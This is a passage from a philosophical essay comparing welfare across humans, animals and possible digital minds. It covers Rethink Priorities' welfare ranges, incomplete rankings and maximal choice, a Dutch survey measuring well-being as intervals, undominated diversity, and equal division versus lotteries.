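| Chickens | 0.332 | 0.002 to 0.869 | 0.90 |
| Octopuses | 0.213 | 0.004 to 1.471 | 0.78 |
| Bees | 0.071 | 0 to 0.461 | 0.42 |
| Salmon | 0.056 | 0 to 0.513 | 0.33 |
| Shrimp | 0.031 | 0 to 1.149 | 0.31 |
| Silkworms | 0.002 | 0 to 0.073 | 0.04 |

The median of 0.332 for chickens is an estimate of how intense their experiences can be at a given moment, relative to a human's. It doesn't mean that three chickens are worth one person. To compare whole lives, we would also have to multiply by lifespan. An animal that has half a human's range and lives 10 years, compared with 80 for a human, has a sixteenth of a human's total capacity for welfare.

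The project's main purpose was to compare reforms. Suppose that a hen's range is a tenth of a human's, so that humans run from −50 to 50 and hens from −5 to 5. If moving a hen out of a conventional cage takes it from 50 to 25 per cent of the way between zero and its worst state, it gains 1.25 points. This is 2.5 per cent of the 50 points between a neutral human life and a healthy one, so forty hens would gain as much in a year as one person gains from a year of healthy life. The calculation assumes that each range is symmetrical around zero. If a hen's range were equally wide but ran from −9 to 1, the same reform would be worth 2.25 points, nearly twice as much.

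### How far the results move with the method

At the median of 0.332, about twelve hens would have to make that move to match one healthy human year. It would take about five hens at the top of the interval for chickens and 2,000 at the bottom.

Most of that uncertainty comes from including one model, the neuron count. It lowers the bottom of Duffy's interval for pigs from 0.199 to 0.005, because by the project's count a pig has about half a per cent as many neurons as a human. The median only falls from 0.565 to 0.512, since neuron counts are one model in nine. Someone who trusted only neuron counts would give a pig about a hundredth of the median range and place octopuses slightly above pigs, which reverses the order of the medians.

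The intersection approach can still rank two species whose intervals overlap, because their order may be the same in every model even if the sizes of both ranges vary. It would leave pigs and octopuses unranked because their order also varies between models.

Bees rank above salmon, a result that Rethink Priorities finds implausible but kept because it had no principled way to correct it. Much of the difference seems to come from the probability of sentience. The project had no earlier estimate for salmon, so it started with the one for crabs. Dividing each median welfare range by the median probability of sentience roughly removes the adjustment for sentience, and gives about 0.17 for both bees and salmon.

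In *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*, Brobin (2026) objects that the method records only whether a trait is present. Shrimp and bonobos both count as social, though a bonobo's social life is surely far more complex. He also suspects that a list of 5,000 narrow traits would favour cognitively sophisticated animals much more than a list of 48 does. The list of 48 comes from a later version of the project, which combined three models. One adds up traits, another uses neuron counts and densities, and the third gives every species the same range. The third model can raise the results for the simplest animals, because if it gets a tenth of the weight, no sentient animal's average range can fall below 0.1, whatever the other two models produce.

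Fischer agreed with these criticisms in his reply to Brobin and called the models "toy models" that nobody should trust on their own. He added that better data on neglected species would raise some estimates, while finer scoring of traits would lower others. His defence is a general argument that, if only the intensity of feeling matters, there is little reason to expect large differences between animals, so anyone who claims one should have to justify it.

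That starting point favours small differences before any traits are counted, and a sceptic could equally start with no presumption about how intense a hen's pain is. But Fischer's considered conclusions are less precise than the table and easier to defend. If hedonism is true and the animals are sentient, he gives a probability of 0.65 that the welfare ranges of humans and the farmed vertebrates are within a factor of ten of each other, and 0.6 that those of the invertebrates are within a factor of a hundred of those vertebrates' ranges. These are ranges of admissible weights, much like Sen's, with a probability attached.

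### Similarity, economics and equal capacity

Other researchers have tried to compare species without counting traits. According to Fischer and Sebo, the philosopher Heather Browning argues that assumptions about similarity allow comparisons in some cases. We already assume that similar injuries hurt different people about as much, because human bodies, histories and behaviour are so alike. A zoo that divides its keepers' time between two closely related monkey species could make the same assumption. The assumption is weaker for a monkey and an octopus, so the method works best for similar species, which were already the easiest to compare.

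Mark Budolfson and Dean Spears adapted formal tools from economics. Budolfson, Espinosa and colleagues blame the neglect of animals in policy partly on the lack of a way to measure effects on humans and animals together. Economists often use a social welfare function, a formula that combines everyone's welfare into one total. A simple version for several species would be

W = N₁R₁a₁ + N₂R₂a₂ + …

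where N is the number of beings of each kind, R is the size of their welfare range and a is how well they are doing as a share of it. Suppose a reform lowers a by 0.01 for 100 people and raises it by 0.1 for 10,000 hens. If a human's R is 1, the people lose 1 unit and the hens gain 1,000R. The reform raises the total if a hen's range is more than a thousandth of a human's. The formula makes it easy to find this break-even value, but we need other evidence to decide whether a hen's range exceeds it.

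Višak (2022), in *Capacity for Welfare across Species*, defends a much simpler answer, which Fischer and Sebo describe as the view that animals have equal capacities for welfare. Every R is then the same, and the ant that is halfway to its worst state is worse off than the elephant. On this view, we don't need to estimate ranges, and we can't discount a hen's welfare merely because its pleasures are unlike ours.

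Assuming equal capacity is still a choice of weights. It implies that a thriving ant does as well as a thriving person, which some people will accept because each has everything that could make its own life good. But if an ant can feel only faint discomfort, it seems wrong to treat its worst state as equal to human agony. If the view also covered digital minds, the best state of a mind that cared only about its fourteen stars would count as much as the best human life. Rethink Priorities left its own equal-range model out of the 2023 results because critics could accuse it of favouring animals.

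### Why the method may fail for digital minds

Animals evolved from common ancestors, have nervous systems made of similar cells, and probably use pain for similar purposes. Fischer and Sebo argue that these similarities in origin, structure and function justify treating an observable trait as a sign of how intense an animal's feelings are. A digital mind might have none of these similarities to animals. Even if animals that process more information feel more intensely, the same amount of processing in silicon might come with much more feeling, much less, or none. We may be unable to work out how human pain compares with whatever state makes an AI system avoid something.

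A further problem, which Mogensen, Saad and Butlin raise in *Digital Minds*, is that agency, consciousness, emotion and the capacity for pleasure and pain seem to occur together in animals but could occur separately in digital minds. A digital mind might be conscious and good at learning and planning but unable to find anything pleasant or unpleasant. It could have most of the traits on Rethink Priorities' list and score close to a human, even though its welfare range would be zero on a hedonist view.

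The allowance for speed would also go wrong for digital minds. The project put the chance that flicker speed affects an animal's welfare range at 28 per cent. This makes only a modest difference for animals, because their flicker speeds are not vastly different from ours. But if a digital mind ran a thousand times faster than a person, the same 28 per cent chance that speed multiplies the range would give an expected multiplier of 0.72 × 1 + 0.28 × 1,000, or about 281. The final figure would then depend almost entirely on a guess about speed rather than on the mind's traits.

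Duffy's method for estimating sentience compares an animal's traits with those that sometimes occur unconsciously in humans, a check that might transfer better to AI systems. If people can learn something without being aware of it, the same learning in a fly is weak evidence that the fly feels anything. Similarly, we could compare an AI system with software that nobody thinks is conscious, and ignore the traits they share. This could make us less likely to attribute sentience to a system wrongly, but it wouldn't measure how intense the system's experiences were if it had any.

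### Fischer and Sebo's case for trying anyway

Fischer and Sebo think such comparisons may still be possible, and the first of their four reasons is historical. Experts once doubted that anyone could compare welfare between two people, and later doubted it between species, but researchers found methods good enough for some purposes in both cases. This is modest support, because those methods relied on shared anatomy and evolution. A detailed simulation of a human brain might have enough in common with us for researchers to find such methods again, but a digital mind with an unfamiliar design might not.

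They also point out that many decisions need only a rough comparison. If a house is burning and we can save either an elephant or an ant, it's enough to know that the elephant would probably suffer more. To find a policy that benefits some beings and harms none, we need to know whether each effect is good or bad, but not how strong it is. I think this is their most useful point for anyone who already accepts incomplete rankings. But it may be hard to tell whether an effect on a digital mind is good or bad. Mogensen and colleagues know of few theories of pleasant and unpleasant experience detailed enough to show what to look for in an AI system.

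Another reason for hope is that a digital mind, unlike an ant, might describe its experiences. Fischer and Sebo accept that it is reasonable to distrust AI testimony now, but expect that better research on AI systems could justify giving some of that testimony at least a little weight. Even an honest report would leave the problem of units, since a 7 out of 10 for distress might not mean the same from Anna as from a digital mind.

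Finally, welfare may not consist only of experiences. If it consists of satisfied desires or a list of goods, we can observe more of it. We can check whether a digital mind has learned something or kept up a friendship without knowing how either felt. This helps most with an approach like Sen's, since functionings are partly observable. But someone must then decide how much weight to give learning relative to friendship, a choice that hedonism avoids.

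Fischer and Sebo concede that some comparisons may be impossible even in principle. Pain in two animals may be the same type of state at different intensities, while the closest state in a digital mind may be of a different type, so there would be no common intensity to compare. There would also be no common scale if Korsgaard is right that we can judge a life only by the standards of its own kind. Fischer and Sebo argue that the research is still worthwhile, even if it will probably fail, because so many lives could depend on these comparisons. That is a good reason to fund the research, and they are careful not to treat it as evidence that a common scale exists.

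It also complicates their suggestion for handling disagreement about what welfare is. They propose estimating how much welfare a being can have under each theory and combining the estimates according to how likely each theory is. Suppose we give a 60 per cent probability to a theory on which a digital mind's welfare range is half a human's, and 40 per cent to one on which the two are incomparable. We can't average 0.5 with "no answer". If we leave out the second theory, we get 0.5, as though we were certain of the first. If we count it as zero, we get 0.3, which treats a mind we can't compare with humans as one with no welfare.

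### Recent attempts to include AI systems

Researchers have begun to describe AI welfare in numbers, but none of this work provides a tested common scale. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to suppose that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The median respondent expected digital minds' combined capacity for welfare to match that of a billion humans within five years. Most doubted that "super-beneficiaries", with more than a thousand times a human's capacity, would contribute much to the total in the first ten years. These forecasts use the human as a unit but include no method for converting a digital mind's capacity into that unit. The same total could come from a billion minds with human capacity or a million minds with a thousand times that capacity.

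*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) gives language models a questionnaire designed for people. The questions cover autonomy, control over one's surroundings, personal growth, good relations with others, purpose in life and self-acceptance. One experiment tests whether a model's answers stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning doesn't. This is a sensible first test, because answers that change with the wording can't measure anything stable. But consistent answers wouldn't show that a high score for autonomy means the same for a language model as for a person, or that the model has any welfare to measure.

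*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) grades the evidence about an AI system separately on five dimensions instead of giving it a single score. The dimensions include consciousness, the capacity for good and bad feelings, awareness of its own mental states, and a sense of itself as continuing over time. If one system's grades are at least as high as another's on every dimension and higher on at least one, it has the better claim to protection on this evidence. But the grades measure only the strength of the evidence, so strong evidence of mild discomfort can get a higher grade than weak evidence of agony. The grades can help people decide which systems to be careful with, though they don't measure how well any of them is doing.

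### Does a proxy score answer the weighting problem?

A hedonist could put animals, humans and AI systems on one scale, because how much dust-bathing counts against reading would depend on how good each one feels. Rethink Priorities' traits are evidence about that. Giving some traits five times the weight of others is then a claim about which evidence is more reliable, and it could be wrong. Weights on functionings, such as those the women in Mchinji gave to physical strength, are judgments about what matters, and no measurement could show them to be wrong in the same way.

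At present, though, we cannot check whether the fivefold weight is mistaken. Rethink Priorities acknowledges that it has no independent check on its estimates. We can test a new thermometer against an old one, but nobody has another instrument for measuring the intensity of a hen's pain. The result therefore depends on the choice of traits, their weights and the formula for combining them, much as it does in any other index.

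Someone who rejects hedonism has a deeper objection, because the score counts only feelings. If Anna spends a miserable afternoon reading a difficult novel but considers it one of the best things she has done all year, the score counts the afternoon as bad for her. Rethink Priorities argues that rejecting hedonism should lower its animal estimates by about two-thirds at most, since pleasure and pain matter a great deal on nearly every theory. That would lower the median for pigs from 0.515 to about 0.17. But the size of the reduction depends on how much weight pleasure gets relative to everything else. An index of functionings has to set that weight, and using the score means assuming one.

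Welfare ranges may be more useful for comparing lives on a single dimension, such as freedom from suffering, than for ranking whole lives. Suppose isolation takes a hen halfway to its worst state and a person 3 per cent of the way to hers. If a hen's range is r times a human's, and both ranges are symmetrical, the hen suffers more whenever 0.5r is greater than 0.03, or r is greater than 0.06. Fischer thinks that if hedonism is true and hens are sentient, r is more likely than not to be at least 0.1. Anyone who accepts that as an estimate of how intensely a hen can suffer has some reason to think the isolated hen is worse off on this dimension, without having to decide how valuable human capabilities such as reading are. We can't yet do the same for a digital mind, because we have no comparable evidence for ruling out any value of r, including zero.

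## What can be decided while the ranking stays incomplete?

A government has to divide a river's water even if nobody knows how much a wetland bird's welfare counts against a farmer's. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) called this problem "decisional inescapability". People may have to choose before they have finished judging, but he thought they could still choose reasonably.

### Optimal and maximal options

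An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other available option. It is maximal if no available option is better. In a consistent ranking that ranks every pair, the maximal and optimal options are the same. But if neither of two options is better and they aren't equally good, an option can be maximal without being optimal.

Suppose the government has three plans for the river. One is better for the farms, another is better for the wetland, and the third wastes so much water that it is worse than either. If the first two plans are unranked, neither is optimal, because neither is at least as good as the other. But both are maximal, because no plan is better than either of them. The government can therefore reasonably choose either one, but not the wasteful plan. At least one option is maximal whenever there are finitely many options and the ranking has no cycles. In the cycle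 between the dog and the cat, every life ranked below another, so none was maximal.

Sen illustrated the point with Buridan's ass, which starved between two haystacks. He preferred to suppose that one haystack was better and the ass couldn't work out which, rather than that the ass was indifferent, as people usually say, since an indifferent ass would have lost nothing by eating either. Either haystack would still have been better than starving. Similarly, a government that leaves the river undivided while it studies the birds may harm both the birds and the farmers. Sen considered advice to find more information an evasion when the decision has to be made now.

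When there are many dimensions, nearly every option may be undominated, as in the tests by Allmendinger and colleagues, so a rule against choosing dominated options would exclude almost nothing. Narrowing the range of weights excludes more options. Sen accepted that if several maximal options still remain, we can't choose between them by reasoning alone.

When the ranking leaves a choice open, the chooser's own interests may settle it. If people settle every unranked conflict with hens in favour of people, each decision is permissible, but the pattern looks like bias. Sen (1997) argues that how we should assess a choice can depend on who makes it. One could extend that idea by giving unranked conflicts between people and animals to a body that gains nothing from the result.

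### When permitted choices add up to something worse

A series of permitted choices can also leave everyone worse off than another series would have. Suppose a farm can pay for one improvement each year. In the first year, it can raise the people's welfare by 2 units or the hens' by 3. In the second year, it can raise the people's by 3 or the hens' by 2. The owner thinks a unit for the hens is worth between half a unit and two units for the people. The hens' improvement is therefore worth between 1.5 and 6 units in the first year and between 1 and 4 in the second, so the owner can't rank the options in either year. If the owner chooses the people's improvement first and the hens' second, each group gains 2 units, but the opposite choices would have given each group 3.

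| First year | Second year | People's total gain | Hens' total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 5 | 0 |
| Hens | People | 3 | 3 |
| People | Hens | 2 | 2 |
| Hens | Hens | 0 | 5 |

An owner who alternates between the people and the hens, starting with the people, ends up with 2 units for each group when each could have had 3. This outcome is worse for both groups, so we can rank it lower without an exchange rate between them.

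Gray's choice between saving a life and winning money leads to the same problem. Someone who has won the larger sum is permitted to give it up to save the life, and then to give up saving the life for the smaller sum. After both exchanges, the person has less money and has saved nobody.

One reply is to choose among whole plans instead of single steps. The owner would compare the four rows of the table, reject the plan that gives 2 units to each group, and keep to one of the other three. Philosophers call sticking to such a plan resolute choice. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray, 2013) interprets it as cooperation between a decision maker's successive selves, and proposes ways to carry it out that avoid dominated strategies and are practical to compute. The paper is about people who depart from expected utility, the standard rule for choosing under risk, so applying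 its idea to incomplete rankings extends it.

A farmer or a government often doesn't know what the next decision will be, but it could treat each choice as a precedent. Favouring the people in the first year makes sense only if a unit for the hens counts for at most two-thirds of a unit for people, because otherwise 3 units for the hens would be worth more than 2 for people. Favouring the hens in the second year makes sense only if a unit for them counts for at least one and a half units for people, so no single exchange rate justifies both choices. Following the precedent would mean favouring the people again, and the total of 5 units for people and 0 for the hens is at least undominated.

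Precedents keep the choices consistent, but they can turn an arbitrary first decision into a permanent rule. The hens on this farm would get nothing in either year because the owner happened to choose the people the first time. If the owner had chosen the hens first, the precedent would be that a unit for them counts for at least two-thirds, which would still allow either choice in the second year.

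A critic may also object that the owner's second decision should depend only on what can still be changed. Otherwise, two farms facing the same choice today would have to decide differently because of what they did last year. That seems less strange when an institution is deciding than in a single swap of goods, since governments and courts already treat earlier decisions as a reason to decide later ones the same way.

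### Finding the worst off when well-being is an interval

Many policies give priority to whoever is worst off, which requires more than finding an option that nothing beats. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, studied how the search for the worst-off changes when people can't fully rank their own possible lives. They measure well-being by equivalent income, which is the monthly income that, combined with perfect health and perfect social relations, would be exactly as good for a person as their current life.

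Someone who can't rank every pair of lives has an interval of equivalent incomes, rather than the single one a complete ranking would give. Suppose Ben prefers his own life to perfect health and company on €1,000 a month, but prefers perfect health and company on €1,100 to his own life. If he can't decide about the incomes in between, his equivalent income is the interval from €1,000 to €1,100.

The survey found each person's interval by repeated halving. Suppose Anna has €1,800 a month. The first question offers her a life with perfect health and company on €900 a month. If she prefers her own life, €900 becomes her lower bound and the next offer is €1,350, halfway between €900 and €1,800. If she prefers the offer, €900 becomes her upper bound and the next offer is €450. The questions stop when the interval is no wider than €1, after ten rounds, or when she answers "don't know". If she answers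 "don't know" at €1,350, her interval stays at €900 to €1,800.

To turn intervals into a complete ranking, we have to combine the two bounds somehow. Burone and Decancq prove that any measure satisfying four axioms must have the form

well-being = (1 − α) × lower bound + α × upper bound

for some α between 0 and 1. The economist Leonid Hurwicz had proposed a rule of this kind in 1951 for decisions made in ignorance. The axioms are:

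1. People with the same interval are equally well off.
2. If both of one person's bounds are at least as high as another's, the first person is at least as well off.
3. A rise in one bound exactly makes up for a fall in the other when the two changes, weighted by α and 1 − α, are equal.
4. If the two bounds coincide, well-being is simply that income.

The choice of α can decide who counts as worse off, as Anna and Ben show.

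| α | Anna's score | Ben's score | Worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | €900 | €1,000 | Anna |
| 0.125 | €1,012.50 | €1,012.50 | Tie |
| 0.5 | €1,350 | €1,050 | Ben |
| 1 | €1,800 | €1,100 | Ben |

Without the theorem's third axiom, we could instead multiply the two bounds and take the square root, which would give Anna about €1,273 and satisfy the other three axioms. Burone and Decancq acknowledge that they chose a straight-line trade-off with a constant α because it is simple. Their broader conclusion doesn't depend on that choice. Any complete ranking needs some rule for trading one bound against the other, and the intervals don't determine which rule is right.

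### What the Dutch survey found

Burone and Decancq surveyed a random sample of Dutch households in February 2022 and analysed the answers of 2,050 adults aged 25 to 75. Twenty-six per cent of them answered "don't know" at least once. They took longer over those answers than over others, which suggests they were thinking rather than rushing. Less healthy people were more likely to answer this way, perhaps because perfect health was further from their own experience.

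Some of these answers may not reflect an inability to rank lives. People who found the questions unclear were more likely to say "don't know". The question asked which life they would choose "without a doubt", so someone with a mild preference might reasonably have declined to answer. Burone and Decancq take no position on the exact cause, although they think much of the difficulty is genuine.

We can still rank many people without choosing α, because someone whose two bounds dominate another person's is better off whatever α is. Dominance ranked about 88 per cent of the roughly two million pairs of respondents. Anna and Ben would be unranked, because her lower bound is below his but her upper bound is above his.

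That figure understates the problem for a policy that helps the worst off. Burone and Decancq compared the tenth of respondents with the lowest well-being at α = 0, where only the lower bound counts, with the lowest tenth at α = 1.

| Group | Said "don't know" | Average monthly income | Average health score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest tenth by lower bound | 65% | €1,606 | 57 |
| Lowest tenth by upper bound | 20% | €1,075 | 59 |
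| All respondents | 26% | €1,798 | 71 |

Probably about 42 per cent of the people in one group were also in the other. The abstract gives that figure and a detailed breakdown in the appendix gives 42.4 per cent, although the results section gives 45 per cent. About 11 per cent of the people in the lowest tenth by lower bound were in the highest tenth by upper bound.

This happens partly because of how the survey treats "don't know". Someone on €5,000 a month who gives that answer to the first question gets an interval from zero to €5,000. About one respondent in twenty answered "don't know" in the first round. That is roughly 100 people, compared with 205 in each tenth. None of them had said they would accept almost no income in exchange for perfect health. More questions might have shown that they were undecided only about a few hundred euros, so the survey probably overstates how far the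 true intervals would change the ranking.

Burone and Decancq conclude that relying on the lower bound gives priority to people who find their lives hard to rank rather than to those with the worst lives. Their conclusion holds for income, but both of the lowest tenths were much less healthy than the average respondent, and by almost the same amount. Some people may have answered "don't know" because illness made the comparison difficult. A policy that ignored them could miss people who were badly off.

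### Why caution favours whoever is hardest to assess

Setting α to 0 seems cautious. It follows what Fleurbaey and Schokkaert call a safety principle, that we shouldn't rank someone as better off when the available information is compatible with their being worse off. But a lower bound can be low either because a life is going badly or because we know little about it. If two people have equally good lives but we know less about one, that person's interval will usually extend further down, so the cautious rule will put that person first.

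Burone and Decancq studied people, and the intervals in their study reflected the difficulty people had in ranking their own lives. The same problem would presumably arise for unfamiliar minds, though their study did not show this, and the intervals would then mostly reflect our own ignorance. Suppose we somehow had a common scale from 0 to 10 and could place a person's well-being between 3 and 4, a hen's between 2 and 6, and a digital mind's anywhere from 0 to 10. If α is below one third, the digital mind counts as the worst off and the person as the best off. If α is above one third, the order reverses. At one third, all three score about 3.3.

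We would give priority to the digital mind only because we knew nothing about how its life was going. With the opposite rule, the person would come first mainly because we understand people better. The midpoint isn't neutral either, since it also ranks the person worst off among the three. All these scores assume that the digital mind has welfare. If it has none, it isn't badly off and has no claim to priority.

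Caution of this kind would also give people odd reasons to avoid research. If the original interval included the truth, better evidence can raise a hen's lower bound but never reduce it. Studying hens could therefore only lower their priority under the lower-bound rule, whereas it could only raise their priority under the upper-bound rule. Someone who wanted help for hens would have a reason to oppose the research under the first rule and to fund it under the second, although the hens' lives would be the same under both.

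Burone and Decancq warn that people might exaggerate their uncertainty if it got them help. A developer could go further by training a digital mind to answer "don't know", or by refusing to let researchers examine it. A rule that rewards wide intervals should at least distinguish beings that someone has made hard to assess from those that nobody has managed to assess.

They suggest helping only those who count among the worst off at both bounds and leaving other cases unresolved. They also suggest narrowing α to a range, such as 0.25 to 0.5, and keeping the rankings that hold throughout it. Among the Dutch respondents, this would rank more pairs than using the full range from 0 to 1. But it would rank no pair among the person, the hen and the digital mind, because the order of each pair reverses at α = 1/3, within that range.

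Identifying beings who are clearly badly off may be easier than finding the worst off. Fattore and colleagues assess each set of survey answers against chosen benchmarks, using only the partial ordering. Suppose the benchmark is a household that struggles to make ends meet, has sometimes received food donations and has seldom received money. Of the 32 possible sets of answers about deprivation in Italy, 6 are at least as bad as this on every question, counting the benchmark itself. Another 11 are no worse on any question and better on at least one. The other 15 are unranked against it. An agency could help households in the first group without deciding how food donations compare with money.

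The same method could direct help to a starving, injured and isolated hen without ranking it against a person. But someone would still have to choose the benchmark, and that would be harder if the benchmark had to apply to several species.

### Undominated diversity

We could ask whether resources are divided fairly instead of looking for the worst off. In *Equal Endowments as Undominated Diversity*, Van Parijs (2016) asks how to treat people as equals when they differ in both tastes and talents. A person's endowment includes talents and disabilities as well as money. Van Parijs argues against the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's proposal to base compensation on how much insurance people would have bought against having few talents or a disability. He instead generalises an idea that the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman had applied to genetic endowments.

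The resulting condition, undominated diversity, forbids any case in which everybody judges one person's endowment to be worse than another's. If everybody prefers Anna's endowment to Ben's, Ben is owed compensation until at least one person no longer prefers Anna's.

This is close to the intersection approach, but it uses each person's actual preferences instead of a set of admissible weights. An advantage is that no official has to decide how much mobility is worth. But one unusual preference can end someone's claim. Suppose five neighbours each say how much extra monthly income would make Ben's endowment as good for them as Anna's.

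| Person | Extra income needed |
|---|---|
| Anna | €900 |
| Ben | €800 |
| Carla | €700 |
| Dev | €600 |
| Farid | €50 |

Farid works from home, dislikes going out and would hardly mind using a wheelchair. Ben is therefore owed only €50 a month. If Farid moved away, Ben would be owed €600, although nothing about Ben's life had changed. The payment equals the lowest amount that anyone in the population names, so a population with more varied tastes will usually owe less to people with disabilities.

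A natural alternative is to let Ben decide and compensate him until he no longer prefers anyone else's endowment, which would take €800. But Farid would then prefer Ben's endowment to his own, since €50 would have been enough for him. If Farid were paid more, Anna, who can walk just as well as he can, would prefer his endowment to hers. No set of payments satisfies all three. Undominated diversity is a weaker requirement, so it can be met when every possible division leaves someone envious.

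Farid's tastes are unusual but presumably genuine, and Ben might come to share some of them, which is at least a weak reason to think Ben's disadvantage is smaller than the others believe. That reason disappears if someone designs the preference. A developer could build a digital mind that doesn't care about moving around and would find Ben's endowment as good as Anna's without extra income. If we count its view, Ben is owed nothing, and one such mind would be enough to end the claims of everyone who uses a wheelchair.

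The developer could also design the mind's preferences to avoid owing anything to the mind itself. Suppose it gives the mind a few minutes of computing time a day and makes it prefer that to any other endowment. The condition is then met, because at least one being, the mind itself, doesn't judge its endowment to be worse than anyone else's. Satisfying the mind that wants only fourteen stars would take just as little.

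Even without designed minds, undominated diversity would require little between species. If a hen prefers a life with plenty of dust-bathing to any life a person could lead, that preference alone keeps its endowment from being dominated by a person's. The condition is more useful within a species. If every being able to judge would rather be a hen in a meadow than a hen in a bare cage, the caged hen has a claim. It is also unclear who counts as able to judge, since Farid can imagine using a wheelchair much better than a hen can imagine reading.

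We could disregard preferences that are uninformed, or that nobody else could come to share. That might exclude the preferences of the developer's mind and keep Farid's. But someone would have to decide which preferences are too strange to count, and a hen's preferences are strange by human standards. This raises Arneson's worry again about judging lives by other people's idea of the good.

Using the median answer instead of the lowest would also reduce the influence of a single unusual mind, but copies of one mind could shift the median as easily as they could shift Sakamoto's choice of a middle individual. Adding six copies of a mind that needs no extra income to the five neighbours would lower the median from €700 to zero.

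### Equal division and lotteries

Fischer and Sebo have called for procedures that don't require welfare comparisons, and equal division is perhaps the simplest. A government could divide a river's spare water equally between the farms and the wetland without deciding whose life matters more. It would still have to choose water as the thing to equalise, and count the farms together as one claimant and the wetland as another. If it gave every farmer and every bird an equal share, nearly all the water might go to the birds.

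Equal shares can also be wasteful. Suppose a person and a hen divide 12 units of grain and 12 square metres of dust-bathing ground, so that each gets 6 of both. The person has no use for the ground, and the hen can eat only 2 units of grain. If the hen's guardian trades 4 units of grain for the person's ground, both gain by their own values, though this doesn't show that they are equally well off.

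Some things lose their value when people divide them. If two animals each need 8 litres of water to survive and there are only 10 litres, both will die if they get equal shares. A lottery would save one and give each an equal chance. Whichever animal wins, one does better than under equal division and neither does worse, so we can prefer the lottery without weighing one animal's life against the other's.

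A lottery is also a reasonable way to choose between options that remain unranked after careful thought. Ashraf could toss a coin to decide which attack to stop, and a government could use a lottery to avoid always favouring its own species. But a lottery isn't justified when two conflicting claims can be ranked. If every admissible set of weights ranks saving a person's life above sparing a hen a moment's discomfort, a coin toss would give the hen's claim a 50% chance of prevailing for no reason.

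Holding a separate lottery for each choice can produce the same bad sequences as other permitted choices. If the farm owner tossed a coin each year, there would be a one-in-four chance of favouring the people in the first year and the hens in the second, which would leave each group with 2 units instead of 3. A single lottery among the three undominated plans would be better. If each individual gets one ticket, a digital mind could improve its side's chances by copying itself, much as it could collect more shares under equal division.

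Incompleteness makes it hard to compare equal division with a lottery when both are possible. Suppose a coin toss would give either the farms or the wetland 10 units of benefit and the other nothing, while a shared scheme would give each of them 5.1 units. The admissible weight on the farms runs from 0.1 to 0.9, with the rest on the wetland. Under any of these weights, the coin toss is worth 5 on average and the shared scheme is worth 5.1, so the shared scheme ranks higher under the intersection approach.

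Yet the shared scheme isn't better than either result of the toss. A win for the farms or the wetland is worth 9 if the winning side has a weight of 0.9. The government would prefer the shared scheme before the toss, but whichever side won, it could no longer say that sharing would have been better.

*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) examines conflicts of this kind. Under its Negative Dominance axiom, we can prefer one gamble to another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. The paper proves that this axiom is incompatible with Independence, a standard axiom of decision theory, when preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes are incomplete. Independence requires that mixing two gambles with the same chance of the same third outcome doesn't change which is better. Averaging under each set of weights satisfies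 Independence, which is why it violates Negative Dominance in the river example.

The paper treats the conflict as a reason to explore theories that give up Independence. On such a theory, the government couldn't call the shared scheme better than the coin toss merely because its average is higher under every set of weights. It could still choose to share because the farmers and the birds would each be certain of getting something, whereas the toss would give them equal chances but leave one of them with nothing.
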